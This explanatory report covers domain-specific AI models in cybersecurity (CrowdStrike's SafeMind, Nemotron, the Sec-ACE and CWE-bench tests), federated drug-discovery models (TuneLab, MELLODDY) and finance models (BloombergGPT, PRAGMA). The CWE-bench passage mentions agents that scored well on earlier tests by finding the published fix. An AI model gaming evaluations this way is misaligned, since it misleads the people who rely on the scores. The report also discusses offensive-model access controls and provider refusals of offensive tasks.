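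Recognising flawed code was much harder. One test pairs each vulnerable piece of code with a repaired version and gives credit only if the model classifies both correctly. The 8B MiST got 10% of pairs right when answering directly and 15% when it reasoned first. Guessing at random on each piece would get 25%. A model can score below chance because the two versions often look very similar, and giving the same answer for both earns no credit.

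These averages also depend heavily on which tests they include. Foundation-Sec-8B beat Qwen3-8B by about five points in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but the chat versions of the two models scored almost the same in those by Suryanto and colleagues. Neither project tested its model thoroughly on live telemetry or triage, and Ovadia and colleagues warn against using their results to judge whether a model is ready for security operations.

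### How CrowdStrike built SafeMind

CrowdStrike can train on private records that are closer to that work. In an earlier project, it built training data from the queries its analysts write to search telemetry. They write millions a year but don't record in plain English what each one is for. CrowdStrike removed queries that differed only in details, replaced real addresses and computer names with fake ones, and had two language models write the question that each query answered. It then used LoRA to fine-tune an open-weight NVIDIA model on the pairs of questions and queries.

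Fine-tuning raised the share of valid queries in CrowdStrike's query language from 58% to 96%, just above the 94% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a valid query can still return the wrong events. On a separate measure of whether queries had the right meaning, the fine-tuned model scored only 2.50 out of 5, and Claude scored 2.35.

SafeMind, which CrowdStrike launched on September 1, 2026, is much more ambitious. Its offensive model, Red Tempest, looks for ways into a system, and its defensive model, Blue Solano, tries to close them. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the training data includes telemetry from customers' computers, threat intelligence, its analysts' notes on events and fifteen years of incident-response work. Using the telemetry raises the question of whether customers consented. CrowdStrike says it builds SafeMind's models on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open-weight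 models, but NVIDIA (2026) mentions Nemotron only in connection with the defensive side and says Blue Solano is built on Nemotron 3 Super.

NVIDIA also describes how CrowdStrike trained a version of Nemotron 3 Super to write and repair detection rules. After continued pretraining on security text, CrowdStrike fine-tuned it on 9,349 examples, many of which showed how to fix a faulty query. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model wrote a query, and software ran it on artificial logs alongside a correct reference query. If the query failed, the model received the error message and had up to five attempts to repair it, with no reward if the query still failed.

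A working query earned a score based on how far its results overlapped with those of the reference query:

F1 = 2 × matching events ÷ (events returned by the model's query + events returned by the reference query)

If the reference returns 10 events and the model's query returns 12, of which 8 match, the score is (2 × 8) ÷ (10 + 12), or about 0.73. Missed and irrelevant events both lower the score, and no person has to mark the answer.

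The two companies tested the approach in an isolated simulation of NVIDIA's computing infrastructure. An offensive agent carried out an attack while CrowdStrike's sensors recorded it. A defensive agent compared the recording with the existing rules, wrote new ones for anything those rules had missed and checked them against the recording. The offensive agent then attacked again with information about the new defences, and the cycle repeated.

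Ordinary telemetry can contain attacks that nobody has noticed, so its events can't be labeled with certainty. The simulation avoids this problem because the attacking agent's log shows which events were part of the attack. But the defenders learn only about attacks that the offensive model can produce, on a network that may differ from a customer's.

### What SafeMind's results are worth

At the launch, CrowdStrike claimed a 29% higher detection rate, remediation (removing the intruder and fixing the weakness) six times as fast, and 99% lower costs. It was comparing against "leading frontier models and open-source baselines", but did not name them. It also didn't give a starting detection rate or a false-positive rate, so nobody can repeat the calculation above with its figures. Even if the 29% meant percentage points, a detector that previously caught 60% of attack events would gain about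 three true alerts a day.

NVIDIA gives more detailed figures, but they also come from the companies involved. It reports that in CrowdStrike's internal evaluations, Blue Solano was 13% more accurate than the best proprietary general model tested, at 97% lower cost. NVIDIA does not name that model or define accuracy, which can be a misleading measure when attacks are rare. In the example above, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate.

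The simulated attacks provide better evidence, because NVIDIA gives the actual counts. A system built on the Nemotron models and another built on an unnamed leading general model each wrote detection rules after a recorded attack. The companies kept the rules that detected the recording and tried them on eight new attacks of the same general kind:

| Result | Nemotron system | General-model system |
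|---|---|---|
| Rules tested on new attacks | 11 | 35 |
| Rules that detected at least one attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| Of those, rules that raised no false alarms | 4 | 9 |
| New attacks those quiet rules detected | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Rules that also passed a quality review | 3 | 0 |

(This 29% is unrelated to the 29% in the launch announcement.) A larger share of the Nemotron system's rules worked, but the other system produced twice as many working rules, and a gap of this size between such small samples could easily arise by chance. The Nemotron system's advantage was clearer in the quality review. One requirement of the review was that a rule must not depend on particular addresses or computers, and the Nemotron system automatically rejected rules that did. This check is sensible in a product, but it means the review result partly reflects the check.

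The test also provides very little evidence about false alarms because it included only limited harmless traffic, as NVIDIA acknowledges. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless events, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Showing that a rate is below six in a million would therefore take about 500,000 harmless events with no false alarms, ideally from many different companies. NVIDIA calls the work a "directional system-level case study", which seems fair. It suggests that a specialised open-weight system can compete with a general one at writing rules, but it leaves the launch claims largely untested.

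Early customers of SafeMind will not be able to check the defensive claims either. CrowdStrike is initially selling it through a consulting service in which Red Tempest reviews customers' code for vulnerabilities, and Blue Solano, the model behind those claims, is due to be included in later products.

### Why the harness can matter as much as the model

Another reason the comparison of SafeMind with a general model is hard to interpret is that both companies tested whole systems, including their harnesses. In security, much of a harness's value comes from catching answers that look plausible but are wrong.

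In NVIDIA's account of rule-writing, for example, the harness first gives the model a list of the fields that exist in CrowdStrike's telemetry, which makes it less likely to invent one. Software then checks the syntax of each rule and runs it against the recorded attack. If the rule finds nothing, the harness returns it to the model with an explanation. Finally, a separate model without access to the earlier conversation reviews the rule. Without such a harness, a model has to write a correct rule on the first attempt, including details of a private system that it may have no information about.

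The share of generated rules that detected the recorded attack rose from 16.5% with a default harness and a standard Nemotron model to 41.9% with the specialised harness and the additional trained model. NVIDIA notes that both the harness and the models changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to either alone.

In another test, CrowdStrike used the same class of leading general models to look for vulnerabilities with a generic approach and with its own harness. It found false-positive rates near 80% with the generic approach and about 20% with the harness. The rate appears to be the share of reported flaws that were not real. If both approaches found the same 20 real flaws, an analyst would have to read 100 reports with the generic approach and 25 with the harness. CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model* attributes the improvement to steps such as concentrating on code an attacker could reach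 and checking each finding before it goes to an analyst.

CrowdStrike sells harnesses, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion also somewhat weakens the case for CrowdStrike's own models, because the company says its harnesses work with other suppliers' models too. A customer might get much of the benefit by combining the harness with a general model, and CrowdStrike has not published a comparison showing how much Blue Solano adds.

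General models do seem to need specialized help to find attacks. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Simbian, another security company, gave 11 of them realistic telemetry and asked them to find the attacks. None passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence, according to TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense Out-of-the-Box* (2026). Simbian sells software for this work, and its April results are already several model generations old. Still, they fit the view that a capable model needs more than access to logs to be a good analyst.

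### Comparing models on the same tasks

An outside comparison would ideally give every model the same defensive work and check the results automatically. Checking the results is difficult because, as *CWE-bench* (2026) explains, a working exploit proves that an attack succeeded, but a repair that seems to work may block only one way of triggering a flaw, or may remove the flaw by breaking the software. CWE-bench therefore asks an agent to find and repair flaws in real software without hints, then runs separate checks on security and on whether the program still works. It also cuts off internet access, because some agents had scored well on earlier tests by finding the published fix.

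Detection is harder to check than repair, because when a detector raises no alert, there may have been no attack or the detector may have missed one. CrowdStrike argues that public tests neglect detection and concentrate on software vulnerabilities, which were the starting point of only 31% of the breaches in a 2026 report by the telecoms company Verizon. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* adds that tests rarely count the harm caused by mistakes and often give little weight to time and cost. These are good criticisms. CrowdStrike would prefer to test on real telemetry from the customer concerned, which would be more realistic but would leave outsiders unable to check or compare the scores.

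On December 2, 2026, Cisco released Sec-ACE, a broader public test with 1,294 tasks (Yang and Karbasi, 2026). The tasks cover attack exercises, live vulnerable systems, investigations of intrusions and repairs to real software. In the attack exercises, a model must recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. Software checks that the flag matches exactly and compares answers about intrusions with an answer key. For repairs, a language model judges whether the flaw is gone, and Yang and Karbasi also report whether a known exploit still works and whether the software passes its own hidden tests.

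None of the 28 models in Sec-ACE led in every family of tasks, and none solved more than 79% of the flag exercises. Ten have no offensive scores, in eight cases because the provider refused offensive tasks or did not serve them. Yet these ten hold seven of the eight best scores in defence. The offensive ranking therefore leaves out many of the strongest defensive models, and an average over all tasks would be meaningless for them. The gaps also make it impossible to tell whether the models that are best at defence would also be best at offence.

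Sec-ACE tests models in simple, standard harnesses, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But a product such as SafeMind relies on a far more elaborate harness and could perform quite differently. CrowdStrike published its launch figures three months before Sec-ACE existed, so they cannot be compared with its scores. Since the test is open, CrowdStrike could run Blue Solano on it with the standard harness and then with its own, which would show how much of the performance comes from the model and how much from the harness.

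One of the academics Cisco quotes in support of Sec-ACE says tests should be independent of model developers and that Cisco is well placed to maintain one. But Cisco develops security models itself, so it is not a neutral examiner. In July it released Antares, a pair of small open-weight models that locate known vulnerabilities in code. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported Cisco's claim that they performed similarly to much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a test that Cisco had also created. Cisco has published Sec-ACE's tasks and evaluation software, which at least lets others check for bias.

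### Who can use the offensive models

A model that finds ways into a customer's network can help a security team fix weaknesses before they are exploited, but it can also help a criminal break in. Vendors therefore try to supply the strongest offensive models only to people they have vetted.

CrowdStrike controls access partly by keeping the model inside a service. A customer who buys a code review receives a list of vulnerabilities and does not need direct access to Red Tempest. Organisations that want the SafeMind models and harnesses themselves will have to apply for "trusted access" through Project QuiltWorks, a CrowdStrike programme.

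OpenAI instead gives different users different permissions for a general model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind*, OpenAI reported that its Astra model scored 100% on a test of developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. In another evaluation, it found two previously unknown flaws. Those results required a special access level called Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI initially limited the advanced security functions to a small group of testers. The ordinary version has tighter restrictions.

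Such restrictions also hinder defenders. Kassianik and colleagues list commercial providers' safety rules among the obstacles for security professionals, and the missing scores in Sec-ACE show how often those rules block even a test. The vendor decides who passes vetting. A large bank can probably pass without much trouble, but a small company or an independent researcher may find it harder.

A vendor can restrict access only to models it keeps under its control. RedSage's developers trained it partly on offensive techniques and released it openly, while acknowledging that people could misuse it. DeepHat, another open-weight model, is deliberately uncensored. Both models are small, so vetting users still makes sense for a model much more capable than anything a criminal can download. Vetting helps less as open-weight models catch up, and a company cannot take back a model's parameters once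 it has published them.

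## How do drug companies share models trained on private research data?

Eli Lilly, the American drug company, lets smaller companies use models trained on its laboratory results. In return, they help train later versions without sending Lilly their own results. A young drug company's most valuable secrets are often the structures of molecules it has not yet patented, so it has good reason not to show them to a much larger drug company. Lilly's programme, TuneLab, and several joint projects between large drug companies therefore use federated learning, in which each company keeps its data and shares only changes to the model.

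### What the models take in and produce

Most of the models in these programmes are property predictors, which take in a molecule and return a number or a yes-or-no answer. Chemists usually enter the molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text such as CCO for ethanol. The model might predict how well the molecule dissolves, how quickly the liver breaks it down, or whether it is likely to interfere with the heartbeat. Chemists call these properties ADMET, for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity. Developers train the predictor on molecules that a laboratory has measured, and the loss depends on how far its predictions are from the measurements.

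Protein and genome language models train on biological sequences in much the same way as a text model trains on words. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, takes in DNA and predicts the next of its four letters. The institute trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters from all branches of life. Researchers can use its probabilities to judge a mutation:

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

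If the model assigns the original sequence 100 times the probability of the mutated one, the score is about −4.6. A strongly negative score means the mutation makes the sequence less like those that have survived evolution, which often indicates that it is harmful. Evo 2 can also write new DNA, one letter at a time.

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, was trained to predict hidden parts of a protein from the parts it was given. The hidden parts can belong to the protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or a description of its function. A researcher can therefore specify part of a shape and ask for a sequence that would fold into it. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

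Neither model can predict whether a drug will damage the liver, but a company can fine-tune such a model for a narrower task. NVIDIA's *Training Federated AI Models to Predict Protein Properties* fine-tunes a version of ESM-2, an earlier model in the same family, to predict where in a cell a protein is found. The fine-tuned model takes a protein's sequence and picks one of ten locations.

The large AI companies have also started offering their text models to biologists. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* lists the arrival of Anthropic and OpenAI in biotechnology among the year's main developments. Anthropic's Claude for Life Sciences, launched in 2025, connects the general Claude model to scientific databases and laboratory software. It takes in questions, papers and data and produces text, code and analyses, so much of the specialisation is in the software around the model.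 OpenAI went further by training a model on biological data. It worked with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences to make GPT-4b micro, an experimental model that started as a small text model and was then trained mostly on protein sequences so that it could propose new proteins.

### What TuneLab offers

Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025 with 18 models, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*. Some predict the properties of small molecules, the kind of drug that usually comes as a pill, and others assess antibodies. Lilly estimates in *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access* (2025) that it spent over $1 billion to obtain the training data, which covers hundreds of thousands of molecules. The amount spent is weak evidence of how accurate the models are.

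The range has since grown, though it is hard to say by how much. *Addendum #1* (2026), from Revvity Signals, a software company that distributes TuneLab, lists 46 models for small molecules alone. Many predict the same property as another model, but for a different species or as a category instead of a number. Eight, for example, predict how long a molecule survives in liver microsomes, which are fragments of liver cells containing the enzymes that break down drugs.

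Biotechnology companies can use the models through laboratory software they already have. Benchling (2026), which sells such software to more than 1,300 of them, announced its partnership with Lilly in January. Trivedi's *Lilly TuneLab pharma-powered AI models now in Benchling* describes how the two main models work there. ChemLab takes a SMILES string and predicts solubility, toxicity and other ADMET properties. AbLab takes the sequences of an antibody's two kinds of protein chain, heavy and light, and predicts problems such as clumping or high viscosity, which can make an antibody hard to inject. Scientists then make and test the most promising candidates. A third distributor, CDD Vault, offers some of the models in its software, according to SelectScience's *CDD Vault integrates Lilly TuneLab AI models to accelerate drug discovery*.

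Even a mediocre predictor can be useful for this kind of ranking. Suppose a team has designed 500 molecules, of which 20% would dissolve well enough, and can afford to make 50. If it chose at random, about 10 of the 50 would pass. If the 50 molecules the predictor ranked highest had a pass rate of 40%, 20 would pass for the same laboratory cost.

Access is free, but members must contribute data. Revvity Signals' *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 measurements a year for each company working on small molecules, such as five measurements on each of 200 molecules. An antibody company must measure at least one property for 125 sequences. Old results count, so a company may not need to run new experiments. Members also have to show Lilly their experimental protocols, and Lilly approves each applicant. The free software licences last a year, and a member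 that uses up its starter pack of modelling tokens has to buy more.

Lilly makes no claim on what members discover, according to Drug Discovery News, but it gets models trained on chemistry that its own scientists may never have explored. Aliza Apple, the head of TuneLab, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project". Lilly also develops drugs that may compete with its members' products.

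Lilly and its distributors have published no accuracy results for TuneLab. Lilly's launch announcement, Revvity's terms and list of models, and Benchling's description all leave them out. Lilly has forecast that more than 90% of participants will benefit, but it did not define "benefit".

Useful figures would be easy to give. The developers of SAFIRE, another ADMET platform trained on proprietary and public data, reported at least 75% accuracy and a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4. Random guessing gives a Matthews correlation of 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. This measure is a useful addition to accuracy, which can mislead here, as it does in attack detection, because a model can score well by always giving the more common answer.

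A member company could test the models on molecules it has measured but not contributed, comparing the predictions with its own measurements. The result would be more informative about the models' accuracy on that company's chemistry than a published average.

### How federated learning works

TuneLab launched on a platform from Rhino Federated Computing, which uses NVIDIA's federated learning software, according to Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*. A typical round of training has five steps:

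1. A coordinator sends every company a copy of the current model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own data, inside its own computing environment.
3. Each company sends the coordinator its updated model, or just the changes to the parameters.
4. The coordinator averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model.
5. The coordinator checks the new model and sends it out, and the next round begins.

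The standard way to combine the changes is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced. For each parameter w,

w_new = w_old + Σₖ (nₖ ÷ N) Δₖ

where Δₖ is the change proposed by company k, nₖ is the number of training examples that company holds, and N is the total across all companies.

Suppose one company holds 9,000 molecules and its training changes a parameter by 0.2. Another holds 1,000 molecules and its training changes the same parameter by 1.0. The shared model changes by

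(0.9 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.28

The result is very close to the larger company's 0.2 and far from the smaller company's 1.0. With equal weights, the change would be 0.6.

Weighting by size gives every molecule the same influence, which is sensible when the molecules all come from much the same population. But drug companies specialise. If the smaller company works on an unusual family of molecules, its 1,000 results may be the only evidence about that family, yet they have little effect on the average. The company can partly solve this by fine-tuning the shared model on its own data.

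Revvity's terms do not explain how TuneLab weights its members. If it weighted them by number of molecules, a company that contributed 200 alongside one that contributed 300,000 would have about 0.07% of the influence. A small company would then join mainly to use models trained on other companies' data, since its own data would barely change them.

In Revvity's version of the programme, AI companies chosen by Lilly do the averaging and send back only the combined model. Revvity Signals says this makes it "impossible" for Lilly or anyone else to learn about a member's training data. Federated learning alone can't guarantee that, because a model's parameters can reveal something about the data it was trained on.

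The companies also have to agree on what they are measuring. Lilly asks members for their protocols because one laboratory may test solubility in acid and another in neutral water, and averaging models trained on the two would mix up different properties.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the practical work involved. Apheris, which sells software for federated learning, ran a project in which AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3. This model predicts the three-dimensional arrangement of a protein and a small molecule bound to it. Each company contributed several thousand structures from its own experiments, after converting them to a common format and agreeing on which to include.

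The training took almost a month on 80 graphics processors, 16 for each company. Every few minutes each company sent an update of about 2 gigabytes, and none could continue until every update had arrived. If one company was 24 seconds slower than the others in each round, 100 rounds would take 40 minutes longer. The project also depended on all five companies having their security approvals and computers ready at the same time, which may be harder to arrange than averaging the updates.

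### How much the companies gain

The best evidence comes from MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared predictor. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives its scale as 2.6 billion measurements on 21 million compounds. All ten companies got better models than they had made alone, but the gains were modest. The shared model closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score on yes-or-no questions and 2% on numerical ones:

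share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

The companies' own models had scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the yes-or-no questions. Closing 4% of the gap between 0.70 and a perfect 1.0 would raise a model's score to 0.712. On the numerical questions, a typical score of 0.35 would rise to 0.363. A company might reasonably wonder whether such a small improvement was worth the effort of working with nine competitors.

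MELLODDY's other results are more encouraging. The shared model could give a definite answer at a chosen level of confidence more often, with a median increase of 12%, so it could deal with a wider range of molecules. Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023), who ran the project, found markedly larger gains for safety and for how the body processes a drug. TuneLab concentrates on these properties, so it could gain more than MELLODDY's overall averages suggest. However, the researchers also found that each addition of data helped less than the one before.

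Joint training also improved accuracy in smaller experiments. In NVIDIA's protein example, average accuracy rose from 78.8% when each site trained alone to 81.7% with federated averaging. Rittig (2025), in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*, simulated several chemical companies with private data and found that a jointly trained model was much more accurate than one trained by each company alone, and could do about as well as a model trained on all the data in one place. Real companies' data is harder to combine than simulated companies' data, though, because it comes from laboratories that have worked differently for decades.

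Apheris says its jointly trained OpenFold3 did better than both the public version and any single company's version, but gives no figures. Five drug companies are also running a pilot called FAITE for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Marti Head of Amgen, one of the five, says in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* that companies test these drugs under different conditions and in different formats, which makes it hard for a model to work well across organisations.

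A company with a lot of data has less reason to join, because it contributes the most and may gain little from the other companies' data. BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than big tech infrastructure* (2026) describes how far companies will take part as an open question, since any strategically valuable data a company uses also benefits the others. TuneLab partly avoids this problem by pairing one very large data owner, Lilly, with many small ones. Lilly has already paid for its data, and a start-up working on small molecules can use the models in return for 1,000 measurements a year.

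### Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar molecules

A property predictor learns patterns from its training molecules that may not hold for others. Suppose that in one family of molecules, adding a fluorine atom always slows breakdown by the liver. A model trained only on that family may learn that fluorine slows breakdown in general. In another family, the liver may break down a different part of the molecule, so the fluorine makes no difference. The model would then wrongly predict that fluorine slows breakdown there too.

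Chemists call the range of molecules on which a model is reliable its applicability domain. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* explains that only predictions inside this range can be trusted, so training data that covers a wide variety of molecules is valuable. Lilly trained TuneLab's AbLab, for example, on ordinary monoclonal antibodies, and support for other antibody formats is still in development.

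The usual way of testing a model can hide the problem. Drug chemists make molecules in series, changing one small part at a time around a common core, or scaffold. If a developer has 1,000 molecules in 20 series of 50 and picks 200 at random for the test, each series will have about 10 molecules in the test and 40 in training. The model can then do well by memorizing the results for very similar molecules.

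A scaffold split keeps all the molecules with the same core together, in either the training set or the test set. The developer might train on 16 complete series and test on the other four. The model then has to make predictions about cores that were not in its training data, which is closer to what a chemist needs when starting a new project. If accuracy is much lower on the scaffold test than on the random test, it means the model was relying on similar molecules in the training data.

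Even scaffold splits can be too easy, because two cores may differ by a single atom. In *Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* (2024), Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester compared ways of splitting 60 datasets, each with roughly 30,000 to 50,000 molecules tested on cancer cells. All three kinds of model they tried did much worse when the split grouped molecules by overall similarity than when it grouped them by scaffold. Companies can also train on older results and test on newer ones, which reproduces how they would use the model. *Data Scaling and Generalization Insights for Medicinal Chemistry Deep Learning Models* (2025) used both random splits and splits by date on a company's own large datasets.

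Binding predictions have the same weakness. Boltz-2, an open model released in 2025, predicts how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein. On a public benchmark, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the measured values, where 1 is a perfect match. When its developers, Passaro, Corso and colleagues, tested it on eight sets of private measurements from the drug company Recursion, the correlation exceeded 0.55 on only three.

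Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested four models of the same general type as OpenFold3 on 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. All the structures had appeared after the models' training data ended. The models did well on structures that resembled their training data and much worse on others, and the team concluded that the models were largely memorising. This gives drug companies a good reason to add their private structures to the training data, since these cover molecules the public data lacks.

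Federated learning makes these tests more complicated. If two companies hold nearly identical molecules, one might train on its version while the other tests on its own. They cannot prevent this by comparing lists, because even knowing which of a competitor's molecules resemble your own is sensitive, as *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out. One solution is for every company to assign molecules to training or testing by applying the same rule to each molecule's scaffold, or core structure. Molecules with the same scaffold then go into the same set at every company, without anyone revealing them.

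This makes the missing accuracy figures for TuneLab more important. Lilly's models have learned mostly from the kinds of molecules that Lilly chose to make. A start-up working on similar molecules may get very good predictions, but one working on new chemistry is likely to get worse ones, even though it has the most to gain from a reliable model. Neither company could tell from an overall average how accurate its own predictions would be, so useful figures would have to show how accuracy changes as molecules differ more from those in the training data.

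### Models that could also cause harm

Biological models are dual-use, meaning that people can use the same abilities for medicine or to cause harm. The risk depends greatly on the model. TuneLab's predictors only assess molecules that a chemist has already drawn. Models that design proteins or write genomes are a greater concern because they might one day help someone design something dangerous.

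One precaution is to leave sensitive data out of training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences of concern from the data for the small version of ESM3 that it released openly. A model trained this way has trouble with tasks that depend on the missing data, and users cannot get around this by changing their prompts. But the omission also makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines and antiviral drugs. The protection may not last either, because anyone who downloads the parameters can train the model further on other data.

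Developers can also control access. EvolutionaryScale offered its largest ESM3 model through an online service instead of releasing the parameters, which allows a company to vet users, watch for misuse and withdraw access. TuneLab has similar controls, mainly for commercial reasons. Lilly approves every member, and the models run inside managed software.

Supporters of open release argue, with good reason, that outside scientists can check an open model's results, find its faults and adapt it to diseases that no company finds profitable. University laboratories and health agencies in poorer countries may be unable to afford a hosted service or pass vetting designed for large companies. Supporters also point out that a sequence on a computer is harmless in itself. Turning it into something physical takes skill, equipment and usually an order from a DNA supplier, which can screen the request.

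The counterargument is that these barriers are uneven and may weaken. Not every supplier screens its orders, and better AI assistants could make up for some missing skill. Developers also cannot take back the parameters of a biological or security model once they have released them.

Both sides can be right, because the case for restricting access varies by model. There is little reason to restrict a solubility predictor, or a genome model if an equally capable one is already free to download. The case is strongest for the most capable design models and for a small amount of especially sensitive data. A developer could release a version trained without that data and give vetted researchers access to one trained with it, which would preserve most of the benefits of openness.

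## What do finance-specific models learn from documents and transactions?

Finance companies train models on documents and on transaction records. A language model trained on documents such as news articles and company filings can help an analyst search or summarise them. A transaction model can use payment records to estimate how likely it is that a customer will miss a loan payment or that a card payment is fraudulent.

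### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, was the first company to describe a large language model built for finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training collection of 363 billion financial tokens and 345 billion general ones. Bloomberg trained the model from scratch, whereas most companies now start from somebody else's base model. It stopped training after 569 billion tokens, when the loss on held-out text no longer improved.

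Little of this text was Bloomberg's own. Web pages supplied 298 billion of the financial tokens and company filings 14 billion. Bloomberg's journalism and analysis supplied 5 billion, or 0.7% of the whole collection. The company mainly contributed by choosing good sources and cleaning the text, which it had been doing for its customers for decades.

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open general models, the largest of which, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters. On five public tests of financial language, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the others between 51.9 and 54.4. Several of these tests involve sentiment, which works differently in finance. For example, a headline about a company cutting 10,000 jobs sounds bad, but investors may welcome the cuts.

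BloombergGPT's lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, but part of that lead is questionable. On news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 79.6% and the other models scored between 14% and 21%, below the 33% or more expected from random guessing among the three possible answers. The prompts contained five examples and no description of the task, so the low scores may reflect the prompts more than the models' financial knowledge.

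The comparison also left out the strongest general models of the time. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same five public tests:

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 |
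| Information in headlines about gold | 82 | 86 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 |

The BloombergGPT scores in this comparison were copied from Bloomberg's paper, so GPT-4 and BloombergGPT may not have answered exactly the same questions. That could explain a gap of four points, but hardly one of more than thirty. GPT-4 had no special financial training, yet it was clearly better at answering questions about earnings reports, the task closest to an analyst's work.

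Small models fine-tuned for a single task outperformed both of them on some tasks. A fine-tuned BERT, a much older and smaller language model, scored 95 on the gold headlines. An even simpler statistical model scored 83 at finding names after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on ordinary text. Narrow training was still worthwhile in 2023 when the task was well defined and the examples closely matched it. The results give much less support for training a large model from scratch on general financial text.

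Such a model is also expensive to keep current. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that Bloomberg's training run cost $2.67 million and notes that changing markets would soon require another. Bloomberg has not released the model, so outsiders cannot test how well it still performs.

### Starting from an open-weight model

Continued pretraining costs far less. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (Ponnock, 2025) describes training Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US securities filings. The filings were annual reports, quarterly reports and shareholder-meeting documents from 1,000 companies over ten years. Each run took less than ten hours on one GPU, which would cost roughly $50 at the price Thomson Reuters paid, about $5 per GPU-hour.

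Both models got better at predicting the text of filings. Most of the improvement came in the first 200 million tokens, and the loss had begun to flatten by about 250 million. Ponnock attributes this to the regular structure and recurring vocabulary of filings, which leave a model with less to learn. The learning rate was also low and constant, so a different training schedule might have improved the models more with the same text.

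The loss on Wikipedia text stayed almost constant, which suggests that the models forgot little. But this loss does not measure instruction-following, which collapsed when Thinking Machines trained a chat model on company documents. Ponnock also did not test the models on financial tasks, and a model that predicts the standard wording of a risk warning very well may still misread a balance sheet.

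*The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, that the company Dragon LLM trained and tested on tasks. The company started from chat models, hoping to keep their ability to follow instructions, and trained them on a mix of ordinary documents and worked examples. Financial material made up 54% of about 2 million samples, translation 20% and general text 16%. The rest covered answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, mathematics and code.

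The results depended heavily on the base model. On 13 English financial tests, the finance version of Qwen 32B beat the original on 11. The Llama 70B version won 7 and lost 6, and the Gemma 12B version won 5, lost 4 and tied 4. Caillaut and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which fits the Qwen model much better than the other two. All five models got better at expanding financial abbreviations, especially in French, where the 70B model's score rose from 29% to 37%.

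The Qwen model's gains came with a large loss in coding ability, as its score on a standard programming test fell from 88% to 50%. The team had partly expected this because so little of the training data was code. A bank that wanted one model for both reading reports and writing software would be better off with the original.

The financial models also seemed slightly less faithful to retrieved documents, but the test was unreliable. In one example, the document listed two figures for a company's operating cash flow without indicating the year for either. The language model grading the answers gave 0.20 to "$5,641", which matched the reference answer, and a perfect 1.00 to a full sentence containing the other figure. Caillaut and colleagues suspect that their models scored lower because they were trained to give short answers.

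### How a payment becomes tokens

The digital bank Revolut built PRAGMA, a family of transaction models, with help from NVIDIA. The pretraining data covers 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries, or about 920 events per user (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, *PRAGMA*, 2026). The events include payments, share trades, taps inside the app and messages from the bank.

A bank could write each event out as text and give it to a language model, but this wastes space. Every field name and punctuation mark uses up tokens, and an amount such as 14.99 breaks into fragments that no longer show its size. PRAGMA instead represents each piece of information as a key, a value and a time. About 60 tokens are enough for all the keys, such as "currency" or "direction". The values take one of three forms:

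- **Numbers** go into buckets according to how they rank among all the numbers in the training data. A payment larger than 90% of the others gets the token for its bucket, and zero has its own.
- **Common categories**, such as the type of shop, get one token each.
- **Free text**, such as a payment description, is split into short chunks, as in a language model.

Time needs special treatment because a history may contain two payments a few seconds apart and an account opened years earlier. PRAGMA converts the number of seconds t between an event and the latest one in the history to

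8 × ln(1 + t ÷ 8)

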